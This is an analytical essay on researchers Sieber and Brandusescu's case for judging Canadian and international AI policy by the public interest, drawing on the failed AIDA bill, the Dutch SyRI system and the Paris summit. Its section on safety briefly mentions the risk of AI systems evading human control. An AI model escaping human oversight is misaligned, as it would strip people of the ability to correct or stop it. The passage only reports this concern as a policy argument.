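# Renée Sieber and Ana Brandusescu on judging AI policy by the public interest

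## The authors, the Canadian AI bill and the idea of the public interest

Renée Sieber and Ana Brandusescu are researchers at McGill University in Montreal who argue that governments should judge policy on artificial intelligence by whether it serves the public. Governments more often justify such policy by citing innovation, economic growth or public trust in the technology, but they argue that none of these shows that the public benefits. They base their case mainly on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a Canadian bill that Parliament never passed, and on the AI Action Summit that France hosted in Paris in February 2025.

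Sieber is a geographer who has worked for more than twenty years on public participation in technical fields, first in computerised mapping and climate modelling and now in AI. She also does computer science research, some of it with large language models, so she knows the technology she criticises. In McGill Delve's *Is AI a public good?*, she called the current rush to adopt AI "a hammer in search of a nail" and defended some inefficiency in government. If an algorithm makes a mistake in deciding which children get protective services, a child may die, so she wants people to have the time to do that work properly.

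Brandusescu is Sieber's doctoral student. According to her McGill University profile, *Ana Brandusescu*, she studies privatization and political power in the governance of AI and co-leads AI for the Rest of Us, a project on meaningful participation, which means public involvement that can change a decision. She came to AI from the open data and open government movement, and her Balsillie School profile, also titled *Ana Brandusescu*, lists earlier research at the World Wide Web Foundation. In *Challenging Privatization in Governance by AI*, which she wrote alone, Brandusescu (2025) argues that large technology companies steer the rules whether they regulate themselves or governments regulate them.

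Brandusescu and Sieber have written three relevant texts together. The first, *Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023), is a brief of 15 October 2023 to the parliamentary committee studying the bill. It judges the bill by shared prosperity, the idea, taken from the economists Simon Johnson and Daron Acemoglu, that the gains from innovation should spread equitably across society. Brandusescu put it more bluntly in her testimony, speaking of taking innovation out of the hands of the few, meaning the AI industry, and giving it to the many. *The Paris AI Summit* (2025), an op-ed, followed on 17 February 2025. The third text, *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (2025), is a commentary in the journal *Data & Policy*. They submitted it in May 2024, while the bill was still before Parliament, and revised it ten days after the bill died, so it is part advice and part analysis of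 the bill's failure. They returned to the theme in October 2025, when both criticised a new federal task force on AI for leaning too far towards industry, as McGill University's *McGill Geographers Weigh In on Canada's AI Task Force* (2025) reports.

AIDA grew out of the Digital Charter, a statement of aspirations for the digital economy. AIDA's sponsor was Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department whose mandate includes making Canadian industry more competitive. Work on the Charter began in 2016, and a consultation in 2018 drew 580 participants. In June 2022 the government introduced Bill C-27, the first federal bill to include AI, which joined AIDA to two statutes on privacy and data protection. The AI part surprised Canada's AI researchers, Brandusescu and Sieber write in the commentary. It would have required businesses to assess and reduce risks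 of harm and bias, and to be open about what their systems can and cannot do, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting an American risk framework to Canada. Many critics wanted AIDA cut out of the bill. The minister responded by announcing amendments orally in committee, and more meetings followed. On 6 January 2025, the prorogation of Parliament ended the session and killed C-27 along with 25 other bills. Canada still has no comprehensive AI law, as the law firm Osler's *Finding the balance* (2026) notes. Federal departments must follow Treasury Board rules on automated decisions, but *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the government's register of its own AI systems, describes the effort to bind private companies as stalled.

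The bill clearly fit the innovation framing, in which everyone benefits through a growing AI industry and regulation exists partly to help it grow. The preamble to C-27 called trust "key to ensuring" the growth of the data-driven economy, which was meant to make the country more inclusive and prosperous. The United Kingdom's "pro-innovation" approach of 2023 likewise promised that lighter and more certain rules would bring investment and jobs.

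Companies and international bodies use the phrase "AI for good" for AI as a tool for social goals such as health or climate, and they can point to actual projects, such as systems that track endangered species or collect litter from the ocean floor. But according to Züger, State and Winter (2026), in *Impact Matters!*, the owners of such projects rarely explain in public what they mean by "good", and many projects have no evaluation of their effects. Using the words "public interest" instead does not help by itself. AI Accountability Lab's *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest* finds that people use "public interest AI" for three overlapping things: giving public institutions the means to build their own models, making existing systems less biased, and the same kind of projects that are called "AI for good".

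### Two theories with one name

In the economics of regulation, public interest theory explains regulation as governments' attempt to correct market failures, such as monopoly or pollution, for the public's benefit. The rival explanation, capture theory, is that industries obtain regulation and shape it to suit themselves. The economist George Stigler gave this theory its classic form in 1971. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, applied the idea to AI in the United States using 17 expert interviews. They use "regulatory capture" for cases where industry influence leads to policy that harms the public interest. Applying this definition requires some prior idea of what the public interest is, because otherwise nobody could tell a captured policy from a merely disappointing one.

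Political philosophers and legal scholars have asked what it means for a decision to serve the public, and how anyone could establish that it does. For AI, the most useful guide to their work is *AI for the public* (Züger and Asghari, 2022), which reviews the older literature. The philosopher Virginia Held concluded that no formula can settle what is in the public interest. Because claims about it compete, the term is useful only where some political system can decide between them. Barry Bozeman, a scholar of public management, tied the public interest to a community's long-run survival and well-being, and added that what serves it changes from case to case and over time. John Dewey thought that people partly discover their common interest by debating it with open minds, since their own views may turn out to be misinformed. The legal scholar Mike Feintuck found that British and American uses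 of the term were both grounded in equality of citizenship, with the public interest as a counterweight to dominant groups.

Critics have objected for more than a century that the public interest is too vague a concept to use. Züger and Asghari reply that justice and democracy are vague too, and that some looseness lets each generation restate the ideal. This is a fair defence of keeping the concept, but it does less to show that the concept can decide a particular case. For that, they need the conditions they go on to propose.

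Brandusescu and Sieber use the public interest as a norm, which puts them closer to the philosophers and lawyers. In describing how regulators behave, they lean towards capture theory. In the commentary, they cite Wei and colleagues and worry that a department that both promotes and regulates AI will invite capture. These positions are compatible, because one can believe regulators ought to serve the public and still expect them to serve industry. But in their joint texts they argue from "the public interest" and "shared prosperity" without setting out a public interest theory, either normative or descriptive. The five conditions below are Züger and Asghari's alone.

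### Five conditions and a Dutch fraud detector

Züger and Asghari apply their conditions to particular AI systems. The first condition is public justification. Whoever proposes a system must argue to fellow citizens that it will help with a problem and is better than the alternatives, basing the argument on something the public already shares, such as a constitution or a law. Projects that mainly seek profit do not qualify, even if they do some good and no harm. The second condition is that the system should serve equality and human rights, which involves more than removing bias from data. A social media feed might show misinformation to every group in equal amounts, and so be technically unbiased, while the company that runs it keeps all its power over users.

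The third condition is deliberation or co-design. Züger and Asghari hold that, by definition, no team of developers can work out the public interest by itself, however skilled or well-meaning. The process should involve users, people whose data trained the system, and anyone its decisions affect. The fourth condition covers technical safeguards: accurate results from sound data, privacy, and security. Finally, the system must be open to validation, so that outsiders can inspect it and reach the people who can change it or shut it down.

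Their example of failure is SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs ran from 2014 to 2019 to find benefit and tax fraud. For each project, municipalities, the tax authority and other public bodies pooled their files, and a separate agency pseudonymised and linked them. A risk model then awarded points for indicators such as a sharp rise in a bank balance within a year, with more points for rarer indicators. A total above a preset cut-off produced a potential hit. Inspectors checked the hits for errors and filed risk reports, which could stay on a register for two years. The law did not require anyone to tell the people concerned. In February 2020 The Hague District Court (2020) held that the legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

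Züger and Asghari find that SyRI failed on every count, but on two of them they overstate what the court decided. They write that, according to the ruling, SyRI did not succeed in detecting fraud and so invaded privacy for no public benefit. The claimants did argue that SyRI was ineffective, but the court rejected the argument. It accepted the state's figures for fraud (€153 million in social security, and between half a billion and a billion euros in welfare) as showing a pressing social need, and it saw no legal duty to prove beforehand that the tool worked. The first condition still holds after this correction, but it is much stricter than the law. The court required a compelling aim and a tool that was not plainly unsuitable, while Züger and Asghari require a public argument that the tool is the best one available, so SyRI could pass the court's test and still fail theirs.

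On equality, they say the court found the targeting of poor neighbourhoods discriminatory. The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, but the judges thought this was not necessarily unlawful in itself. The judges were concerned that the model might link people to fraud because of low income or an immigrant background, and they could not check whether anyone had dealt with that risk. The judgment therefore establishes a worrying risk of discrimination that nobody could test, which is a weaker finding than discrimination itself.

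It is easier to show that the law lacked deliberation. It "sailed through Parliament in 2014 without any meaningful debate", according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, and several legislators later had trouble remembering their part in it. Citizens and civil society groups had no role in designing it. The law did contain some safeguards, including pseudonymised data and limits on how long agencies could keep it. But it let 17 broad categories of data into the system, and The Hague District Court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify. Each agency judged only whether its own files were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combined files.

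SyRI failed in court because the state kept its workings secret. The state refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to it, and gave the judges no verifiable information, so they could not even confirm its claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree. The worry about fraudsters has some force, and the court suggested that further legal safeguards might make up for a hidden model, but this law had no adequate ones. Openness to validation therefore seems like the first condition to secure, because without it outsiders can say little about whether a system is accurate or fair.

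Some of SyRI's secrets came out because people sued. Züger and two colleagues have since designed a less confrontational way to examine AI projects. Their audit method, published in *Impact Matters!* in January 2026, combines the five conditions with criteria of environmental, social and economic sustainability. Auditors hold at least four interviews with a project's organisational and technical leads. The interviews include 218 questions, such as why the project uses AI at all, who had a say in the design, and how the team measures the model's performance. The auditors also read the documentation and, where the case calls for it, interview users or people the system affects. They then rate the project on 32 criteria, each on a five-step colour scale from green to red.

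Züger and colleagues had completed two audits when they wrote and planned to cover 15 projects. They do not certify anything as in the public interest, because they see the public interest as something a public negotiates, not a status an auditor can verify. The audits are also limited in practice because project owners must agree to take part and their own staff provide much of the evidence. This suits owners who want to improve their projects, but an operator as guarded as the Dutch state in the SyRI case could decline.

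### The definition from the Paris op-ed

Brandusescu and Sieber belonged to the Paris summit's working group on public interest AI, and they come closest to defining the public interest in their op-ed about the event. They write that it means protecting privacy, dignity and labour, together with "meaningful civic engagement that halts AI systems" when people see a problem with them.

Much of this overlaps with the five conditions. Privacy is one of the technical safeguards, and dignity belongs with human rights. Labour is the clear addition, since none of the five conditions mentions it and workers' rights recur throughout both the parliamentary brief and the commentary. The other difference is who can stop a system. Züger and Asghari want citizens to be able to reach the people who could terminate it. In the op-ed, the engagement itself can stop a system, and the commentary extends this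 to public influence over decisions to ban or decommission systems such as facial recognition.

SyRI's end fits the op-ed's wording rather well. Civil society groups, joined by a trade union confederation, stopped it by taking the state to court, rather than through a consultation. Cohen and Suzor (2024) give a reason to value such legal action in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*. They argue that people need ways to contest decisions together outside voting and deliberation, as a guard against choices that are mistaken, arbitrary or made without them.

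The op-ed does not specify whose objection counts. In the commentary, Brandusescu and Sieber take the public to mean "impacted individuals and groups as well as the general public", and these people can disagree. Residents of a district under surveillance may want a fraud detector removed while most taxpayers want to keep it. The one-sentence definition has no rule for that case, and, as Held points out, somebody has to supply an institution that can decide between rival claims.

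The definition also consists of protections and a brake, and leaves out when the public should want an AI system. The five conditions do allow for that. Züger and Asghari's favourable example is a UNICEF project that uses satellite images to find schools and map their internet access. It had located 23,100 schools in eight countries, but even in this case they found it hard to tell how far the people affected could take part. In Brandusescu and Sieber's standard, the reasons for wanting an AI system have to come from shared prosperity, the demand that the gains from AI reach everyone.

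## Why growth, trust and "AI for good" do not show that the public is served

Supporters of a fast-growing AI industry also promise that everyone will gain, so Brandusescu and Sieber disagree with them mainly about what would make this happen. The preamble to Bill C-27 relied on growth, and on public trust to produce that growth.

### Growth

Economic growth can benefit the public. When each worker produces more, a country can afford higher wages and better public services. Canada cannot keep AI out, because foreign companies will sell it there, and if Canadian firms fall behind, the country may lose jobs while the profits go abroad. CPA Ontario's *Light, Tight, Right* (2025) quotes Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister of AI, as saying, "You're either part of the bulldozer or you're part of the road." Solomon does want some regulation. Clear and light rules might even spread the gains, since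 large firms can pay lawyers to deal with unclear rules and small firms often cannot. Growth also matters to ordinary people. In a US poll described by Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, most adults called growing the economy highly important.

Brandusescu and Sieber reply that nothing guarantees growth will lead to shared prosperity. In the brief, they argue that more data can simply mean more surveillance, which is valuable to advertisers and data brokers but earns hardly anything for the people those companies categorize. For the general claim, they rely on Johnson and Acemoglu's *Power and Progress* (2023), a thousand-year history of technology and prosperity. Johnson and Acemoglu argue that new technology mostly enriched a narrow elite until people forced a change in how society divided the gains.

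This history refutes the idea that growth automatically benefits everyone, since a few clear counterexamples are enough for that. It does not show that the gains from AI will stay with a few people. Johnson and Acemoglu's own account includes periods when the gains did spread, and because institutions, technology and politics all changed together, it is hard to say how much each contributed. The past may also be a poor guide to AI. Workers could often bargain for a share of the gains because employers needed them, and an AI that could do most of their work would weaken that position. Brandusescu and Sieber sometimes claim more than the history supports. In their brief, they move from "there is no guarantee" to predicting that innovation will fail to deliver shared prosperity without strong checks and balances. The first claim is sound, but the prediction needs evidence about AI.

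Canada's plans have the same gap. A leaked draft of the federal AI strategy set a target of up to 250,000 new jobs from AI adoption but included no analysis of the net effect on jobs, according to the Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026). In its 2026 budget, the government predicted that investment in AI infrastructure would be a major driver of growth for the rest of the decade. In LeBrun's *Federal Budget Announces Billions to Boost AI and Build Data Centres* (2026), Hadrian Mertins-Kirkwood, a researcher at the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, said the government was not necessarily wrong but had little evidence that these investments would bring productivity and prosperity.

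Some evidence suggests that Canadians start from unequal positions. A July 2026 survey by the Angus Reid Institute found that people with higher incomes and university degrees were more likely to use AI tools actively, while others mostly encountered AI through app features they had not asked for (Strickland, 2026, *Majority of Canadians Asked in Recent Survey Skeptical of Artificial Intelligence*). In the same survey, 68 percent rejected the idea that everyone has the same opportunity to benefit.

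The C.D. Howe Institute's *Is AI going to lead to mass unemployment and increasing inequality?* has a good reply. It accepts that Black and Indigenous Canadians, younger workers and people with less education hold more of the jobs that automation threatens, but it attributes this to employment gaps that predate AI: "AI inherits the inequality; it does not create it." It also expects change to be gradual, as with earlier technologies. If this is right, an AI law may be the wrong tool, and better schooling or tax changes might do more. But the reply does not show that growth serves the public, because gains distributed through an unequal labour market will be unequal whether or not AI caused the inequality.

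### Trust

Advocates of building trust in AI usually argue that people who distrust the technology will not use it, and so cannot benefit from it. Richard Edelman, whose public relations firm runs a yearly survey on trust, warned that innovation would be "stymied" if businesses neglected public acceptance (Davies, 2024, *US tops public distrust in innovation on eve of Davos*). A later Edelman poll found a strong link between trusting AI and accepting it in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States (Fortune, 2025). CPA Ontario concludes that the Canadian government must first close a "trust gap".

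Brandusescu and Sieber object that this turns trust into social acceptance, which they paraphrase as "let's convince the public that AI is invariably good". Some people have good reason to distrust AI. For example, police have arrested innocent people after false facial recognition matches, and repeating that AI is beneficial does not help those people.

As evidence of distrust, Sieber and Brandusescu cite a poll in which 54 percent of Canadians rejected AI and 17 percent embraced it. The poll (Edelman 2024) surveyed 1,500 Canadians online in November 2023, so its numbers are now three years old. "Reject" is also a strong word, because Edelman used a five-point scale and counted everyone who felt "resistant or hesitant" as rejecting AI, though a hesitant person may just be waiting for better evidence. Edelman also asked about trust directly, and 31 percent of Canadians said they trusted AI,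 19 points below the average for the 28 countries in the survey.

Newer polls used different questions from Edelman's, so the results can't be combined into a single trend, but they are no more positive about AI. In September 2025, Research Co.'s *Half of Canadians Perceive Artificial Intelligence as a Threat* (2025) reported that 50 percent saw AI as a threat to humanity, four points more than two years earlier. In May 2026, the Angus Reid Institute asked whether AI is a force for good in society, and 25 percent agreed, 52 percent disagreed and another 21 percent strongly disagreed. LeBrun reports that the polling firm Abacus Data found a sharper change within 2026, with the share of Canadians who named AI as a leading threat rising from 10 percent in April to 26 percent in November.

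The share of Canadians who use AI several times a day rose from 10 to 16 percent in the eight months to July 2026, according to Strickland. Proof Strategies, a communications firm with its own trust index, also found that personal use grew while trust fell. This weakens the preamble's case, because the industry can apparently grow without trust. Rising use also does not by itself show approval, since people may use a tool because their employer expects it or because it came with their phone.

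General questions about trust also don't reveal what people object to. Strong majorities of Canadians support AI that helps doctors diagnose illness and shortens waiting times, but more than two-thirds are uncomfortable with the health system using tools based in the United States (Richardson, 2026, *Canadians embrace AI in health care, but not U.S.-based tools, survey finds*). A campaign to persuade these people that AI is useful would not address their concern, since many already think it is useful and worry about who controls it.

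Taylor Owen, a McGill professor who sat on the federal AI task force, gives the best defence of trust as a goal. In *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, he argues that trust must come from democratic institutions that can hold AI companies to account if technical fixes do not make AI trustworthy, or if the public does not believe that they do. On this view, governments earn trust, and the complaint about social acceptance no longer applies. Brandusescu and Sieber are close to Owen here, since they write in the commentary that public consultation matters partly because it increases trust in AI.

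Even so, trust would be a poor measure of success, because people's trust in an institution may not match how well it serves them. Canadians already doubt that the institutions Owen has in mind can do the job. The Angus Reid Institute found that 68 percent want heavy regulation of AI even if it slows development, while 74 percent think no government can regulate quickly enough to keep pace. It makes more sense to judge an institution by whether it can find and correct harm than by how many people trust it.

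### Safety

In the commentary, Brandusescu and Sieber argue that AI safety work concentrates on technical risks, such as how well a system performs, and gives less weight to inequality, privacy and the environment. In the op-ed, they add that governments have since narrowed safety to national security, both defensive (cybersecurity) and offensive (information warfare). They point to the UK AI Safety Institute, which had just announced that it would become the AI Security Institute, and they expect companies that sell border surveillance to profit from the change. They write that the aim in Paris was to make AI safe for companies and nation states but not for the public.

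Better performance can make a harmful system worse. More accurate facial recognition, for example, makes it easier to track people. But technical failures and social harms often overlap. A false arrest may begin with a false match, a technical error that testing could catch.

Severe risks are a bigger problem for their argument. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, or if someone used one to attack hospitals or power grids, the harm could reach almost everyone, and poor people would probably find it hardest to recover. No company would suffer all the harm from such a disaster, so companies have too little reason to prevent it. This is a standard case for public action, and some of the work required is technical or belongs to national security. Ortutay and Sanders write that the risk of AI evading human control has become more pressing, and that even leaders of the companies building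 the most advanced models are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. A slowdown could also protect those companies from new rivals, but their leaders' call for one is evidence against the view that they talk about safety only to sell more AI.

People also do not seem to see a choice between safety and social protection. In the October 2026 poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the workforce. Only about half said so of promoting innovation. The poll supports Sieber and Brandusescu's doubts about innovation as the main goal, but it does not support treating severe risk as a distraction from the public's concerns. Bozeman's idea of the public interest, a community's long-run survival and well-being, covers both.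 The definition in the op-ed leaves out survival, and the op-ed lists "continued references to existential risks" next to soft law and complaints about red tape in its account of where the summit went wrong.

Their criticism is stronger when it is about who decides what counts as safe. Owen, who wrote on "Safe AI & Public Trust" for the task force, uses a much broader idea of safety. It includes chatbots that respond badly to people in a mental health crisis, racial and gender stereotyping, and systems that manipulate users to keep their attention. Safety as a goal can include these problems, but they get left out when mostly companies and security agencies set the agenda.

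### Efficiency

Governments also justify AI by its efficiency, arguing that software that does routine work faster frees staff and money for other things. Sieber partly agrees. She told McGill Delve that AI could help a city deploy buses at rush hour, track water use in a drought or process documents quickly. But she objects to this argument when a decision can injure someone, as in her child protection example, because it is "all too easy to remove humans from the loop" and a faster process may leave people too little time to notice a mistake.

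Delay can also injure people. A child may come to harm while a file waits in a queue, and tired caseworkers make mistakes even when they don't use an algorithm. Sieber's point is therefore better put as a defence of time for human judgement than of inefficiency. An AI tool that filled in forms could give caseworkers more of that time, provided the department did not use the savings to cut their jobs. Her example shows why speed is not enough to justify a system, but we would need to compare errors and delays under both processes to know whether the slower one protects more children.

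Canadians seem to share her caution about government use of AI more than about AI in general. In an Angus Reid Institute survey, 70 percent wanted Ottawa to be cautious about adopting AI, and 20 percent wanted it to invest actively to streamline services. Support for active investment was 17 percent among people with household incomes below $50,000 and 33 percent among those above $200,000. Poorer households usually depend more on public services, so they may have more to lose from a bad automated decision, though the gap could also reflect who already uses AI.

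### "AI for good" and the Paris summit

A good AI project is evidence for that project and its safeguards, but it shows little about the technology or the company behind it. The "AI for good" framing makes the broader claim that if AI helps to diagnose a rare disease or protect a forest, then AI serves the public and deserves support. In *Interview with Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker* (Züger, 2024), Hacker, a law professor, thinks that AI applied to genetic data could help patients whom mainstream research neglects, and he complains that German bureaucracy blocks medical research that could save lives. But he also points out that researchers in China use the same combination of genetic data and machine learning on Uyghur and Tibetan minorities, with links to severe human rights abuses.

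Both scholars worried about the label "AI for good". Hacker said it was hard to define "good" separately from companies' interests and warned of "ethics washing". Klinger argued that claims about public benefit are an important part of marketing AI, since profit-seeking companies have hardly any incentive to build it for the public interest. She said the public would ideally fund and control open-source systems, but called this a fantasy for now.

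The Paris summit made "public interest AI" one of its five official themes. Brandusescu and Sieber, who were members of that theme's working group, say the organisers marketed the summit as public interest AI while "the underlying message was deregulation". They describe panels that favoured voluntary codes over binding law, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere promoting safe and trustworthy AI. Around the same time, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI, which they read as a concession to European companies. The summit did launch a foundation for public interest AI, but they say that claims to serve the public mostly amounted to data infrastructure for small and medium-sized businesses. Public participation got little attention, and civil society groups had to organise their own events, as they had at Bletchley Park.

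Abeba Birhane of the AI Accountability Lab, who spoke on a panel under the same theme, had a more mixed view of the summit. She thought it was a step in the right direction compared with the previous two, with diverse participants and timely topics. Her main complaint was that it hardly discussed corporate power, state surveillance or the military race in AI, which she thought took the world two steps back. She also argued that most "public interest AI" amounts to giving the public more AI, on the mistaken assumption that wide adoption must benefit the public.

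These are opinion pieces by people who already held critical views. They disagree about how inclusive the summit was, but agree that its theme put little pressure on the companies and governments using it. Klinger and Hacker's earlier warning makes this more believable, because they described the incentive to use the label this way before the Paris summit.

### Whether "public interest" is any clearer

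In their op-ed, Brandusescu and Sieber define the public interest specifically enough to answer part of the objection that they may be using the phrase as loosely as governments and companies do. Anyone can check whether a policy protects privacy, dignity and labour and lets the public stop a system. Data infrastructure for small businesses does none of these things by itself. Readers can therefore use the definition to identify empty uses of the label, which is most of what Brandusescu and Sieber needed it for in Paris.

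Brandusescu and Sieber are less careful in the brief, where they complain that industry dominated the government's consultations while few people "representing the public interest" attended. They seem to mean civil society, but they do not show that it represents the public. Unions and advocacy groups speak for their members and causes, which may conflict with each other or with what most people want. Birhane acknowledges that it would be difficult or even impossible to agree on what the public wants, or even on who the public is, but writes that it would be more absurd to assume that companies or governments share its interests. This is a good reason to distrust powerful institutions that claim to serve the public interest, but it does not entitle their critics to speak for the public.

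The vagueness is most harmful when members of the public want conflicting things. In the Angus Reid Institute's May 2026 survey, 46 percent of Canadians said the country needs its own AI infrastructure to keep digital services under Canadian control, while 68 percent would oppose a large data centre within a few blocks of their home. The op-ed's definition does not settle which of these views should prevail.

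## What the public interest would demand of AI regulation

Brandusescu and Sieber wanted the government to drop AIDA and start again. Hemmadi (2023) reports in *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work—or a do-over* that some civil society groups were still trying to improve the bill because many members of Parliament seemed willing to keep advancing it. Brandusescu and Sieber thought amendments would not fix the bill's main problems, which were who had written it, who would enforce it and who had been left out. Their remedies are mostly institutions, which partly answers Held's point that somebody has to decide between rival claims about the public interest.

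### An independent regulator

AIDA would have created an AI and Data Commissioner to enforce the law, with penalties including fines of up to $10 million or 3 percent of a firm's global revenue. ISED's minister would have appointed the commissioner and chosen which powers to delegate. ISED also had a large part in defining "high-impact" systems, which were the systems the law's main duties covered. Brandusescu and Sieber object to one department holding these powers while also promoting the industry. They want other departments to lead the drafting of a new law, and a body at arm's length from both government and industry to oversee it.

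Their worry makes sense even if everyone at ISED is honest. When a regulator blocks a product, the company complains immediately and the minister can see the lost investment. The harm from a product that should have been blocked may take years to appear, and the people it affects may never learn that an AI system was involved. A minister whose job is to promote the industry will feel the mistake of blocking a product much more than the mistake of allowing a harmful one.

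A senior government official told Hemmadi that other commissioners, such as those for competition and patents, also have ties to ISED, and that the AI commissioner needed to stay close to the department's policy work. This is reasonable, since a regulator that knows nothing about policy or technology will make bad rules. But the Competition Act itself makes the competition commissioner responsible for enforcement, while AIDA left the AI commissioner's powers to the minister's discretion. Giving the AI commissioner fixed powers and a secure term within ISED would have answered part of the objection.

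Brandusescu and Sieber's main evidence comes from nuclear power. Before the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the ministry that promoted Japan's nuclear industry also housed its safety regulator, and people moved between the bureaucracy and the companies. An academic review quoted in the brief concluded that these ties had long weakened the regulator's oversight of safety.

The analogy supports separating the two roles, but it has limits. Japan's regulator had several problems at once, so we can't tell how much separation alone would have helped. Nuclear regulators also oversee a few large, licensed sites, while thousands of organisations can put the same AI model to different uses. And an independent regulator may become too strict if people blame it for accidents but never for delaying useful products.

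Separation would not solve the shortage of independent experts either. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees compared AI to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, because few credible experts were both free of industry ties and unwilling to take an industry job after working in government. A new agency would have to hire from the same small group.

### How strong the evidence of capture is

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider, as an important channel of industry influence. Experts brought up direct advocacy in 13 interviews and influence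 over academic research in 10.

Brandusescu and Sieber overstate this study's findings when they cite it as showing that capture led to missing or weak regulation. The experts worried that capture could have these results, but most did not think that American AI policy was already captured. They also named 14 different goals for regulation in the public interest, so they might not agree on which policies count as captured. None of them said that companies were trying to capture policy through the structure of regulatory bodies, which is the problem an independent regulator would address. However, the United States had no AI regulator to capture at the time, so their silence on this is weak evidence about ISED.

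In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, the hiring of former officials, hype about technology and governments' adoption of industry arguments. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common argument in the articles for limiting regulation was that it stifles innovation.

The study is good evidence that these tactics are varied and that the press reports them often. It can't show how common they are or whether they changed any law, and Birhane and colleagues present it as descriptive. The results depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from the team's own collection but in only 3 percent of the 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search. Labeling the articles also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each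 article independently, and for 35 of the 100 articles they had not identified any of the same mechanisms before they discussed their differences.

Neither study shows that industry captured AIDA. The case for an independent regulator depends more on ISED's incentives and doesn't require proof of capture, just as we don't require proof of bias before stopping judges from hearing cases involving their own families.

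### Audits, bonds and lobbying records

An independent regulator still needs information, and companies have most of it. Brandusescu and Sieber therefore recommend third-party audits, in which an outside auditor gets access to an AI system's internals and tests the system with other data. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors have a reason to please them. Brandusescu and Sieber would have companies pay part of their profits into a public trust that finances the audits. This would break the link between a company and its auditor if the trust also chose the auditor. A levy on profits would collect nothing from a company that loses money while it grows, so a levy on revenue might work better.

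They also want companies to finance bonds that guarantee compensation for harm, as some mining companies must to cover the cleanup of their waste. The brief does not specify how large the bonds should be, although their size matters a lot.

Suppose a company sells a province software that screens benefit claims. The software has a 10 percent chance of a serious fault, which would cost claimants $50 million. Extra testing would cost the company $3 million and reduce the chance to 2 percent. The testing is worth it for society because it cuts the expected harm from $5 million to $1 million. But the company has only $5 million in assets and would go bankrupt before paying the rest. Testing would reduce its own expected loss by only $400,000, so it saves money by not testing.

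Suppose the law also requires a bond for the other $45 million. An insurer guarantees the bond and charges a premium equal to the payout it expects, which is $4.5 million without the testing and $900,000 with it. Testing then saves the company $3.6 million in premiums as well as the $400,000. The total of $4 million is more than the testing costs, so the company tests. If a fault still occurs, claimants can recover all their losses. With a bond of only $20 million, testing would save the company $2 million, which is less than the testing costs. The company would skip it, and claimants could recover only half their losses.

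The insurer can offer the lower premium only if it can check that the company did the testing, so bonds work much better alongside audits. They also work best when someone can measure the harm and trace it to a company, which is easier with a pond of mining waste than with people who never learn why they didn't get a job. No realistic bond would cover a very large disaster. Bonds may also favour large companies, which can guarantee payment more cheaply, and so work against Brandusescu and Sieber's aim of reducing monopoly power.

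Their last accountability measure is disclosure of lobbying. Canada's lobbying registry leaves out much of what consultants do, such as giving strategic advice and hosting events, and their proposal would extend it to cover this work. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence. A registry would show who met the minister, but it would do little about agenda-setting, which also happens through conferences, research funding and the press. It is still worth having because it is cheap and helps journalists and opposition parties ask better questions.

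### Workers

AIDA, as introduced, did not address workers' rights. The minister later proposed to treat AI used in hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal as high-impact, but Brandusescu and Sieber point out that this left protection to a future regulator. The proposal would also have missed many of the people they are concerned about.

Some of these people are data workers abroad who label material used to train AI or remove violent content from it. Brandusescu and Sieber describe content moderators traumatised by this work, and Kenyan workers who have formed unions and sued Meta. The two researchers want Canada to keep out AI companies that take part in human rights abuses anywhere. A complete ban could remove many widely used products and leave the workers without jobs, so it may be better to make access to the Canadian market depend on decent pay and mental health care.

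Gig workers are often independent contractors, so rules for employees may not cover them. A ride-hailing company can calculate each driver's pay from location, past behaviour and demand, and may pay two drivers differently for similar work without either knowing why. Companies can also train AI on the work of writers and artists without permission and then sell a cheaper substitute for it.

Brandusescu and Sieber suggest that an AI act should encourage data unions, an idea they take from Johnson and Acemoglu. One person who withholds data has almost no bargaining power, because the company can use someone else's. A union could negotiate for everyone, so that a platform could not make a deal with one group and use its data to get better terms from the rest. Data unions would work best for data that companies need continuously, such as drivers' trips, and would give much less power to people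 whose writing is already in a training set. Brandusescu and Sieber also propose workers' councils, which would give employees some control over how their workplace uses AI.

Sieber and Brandusescu also want the law to make class actions easier. Cohen and Suzor explain why permission to sue as a group would not be enough. Claimants must also show that the company broke a legal duty and caused the harm, and courts may require each person's damages to be assessed separately. Lawyers have little reason to take the case if the likely damages are small. An AI act would therefore have to create clear duties before class actions could enforce them.

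A federal AI act could do only part of this, because Canada's provinces regulate most employment. Ottawa could set rules for AI products and federally regulated workplaces, but it would need the provinces for much of the rest.

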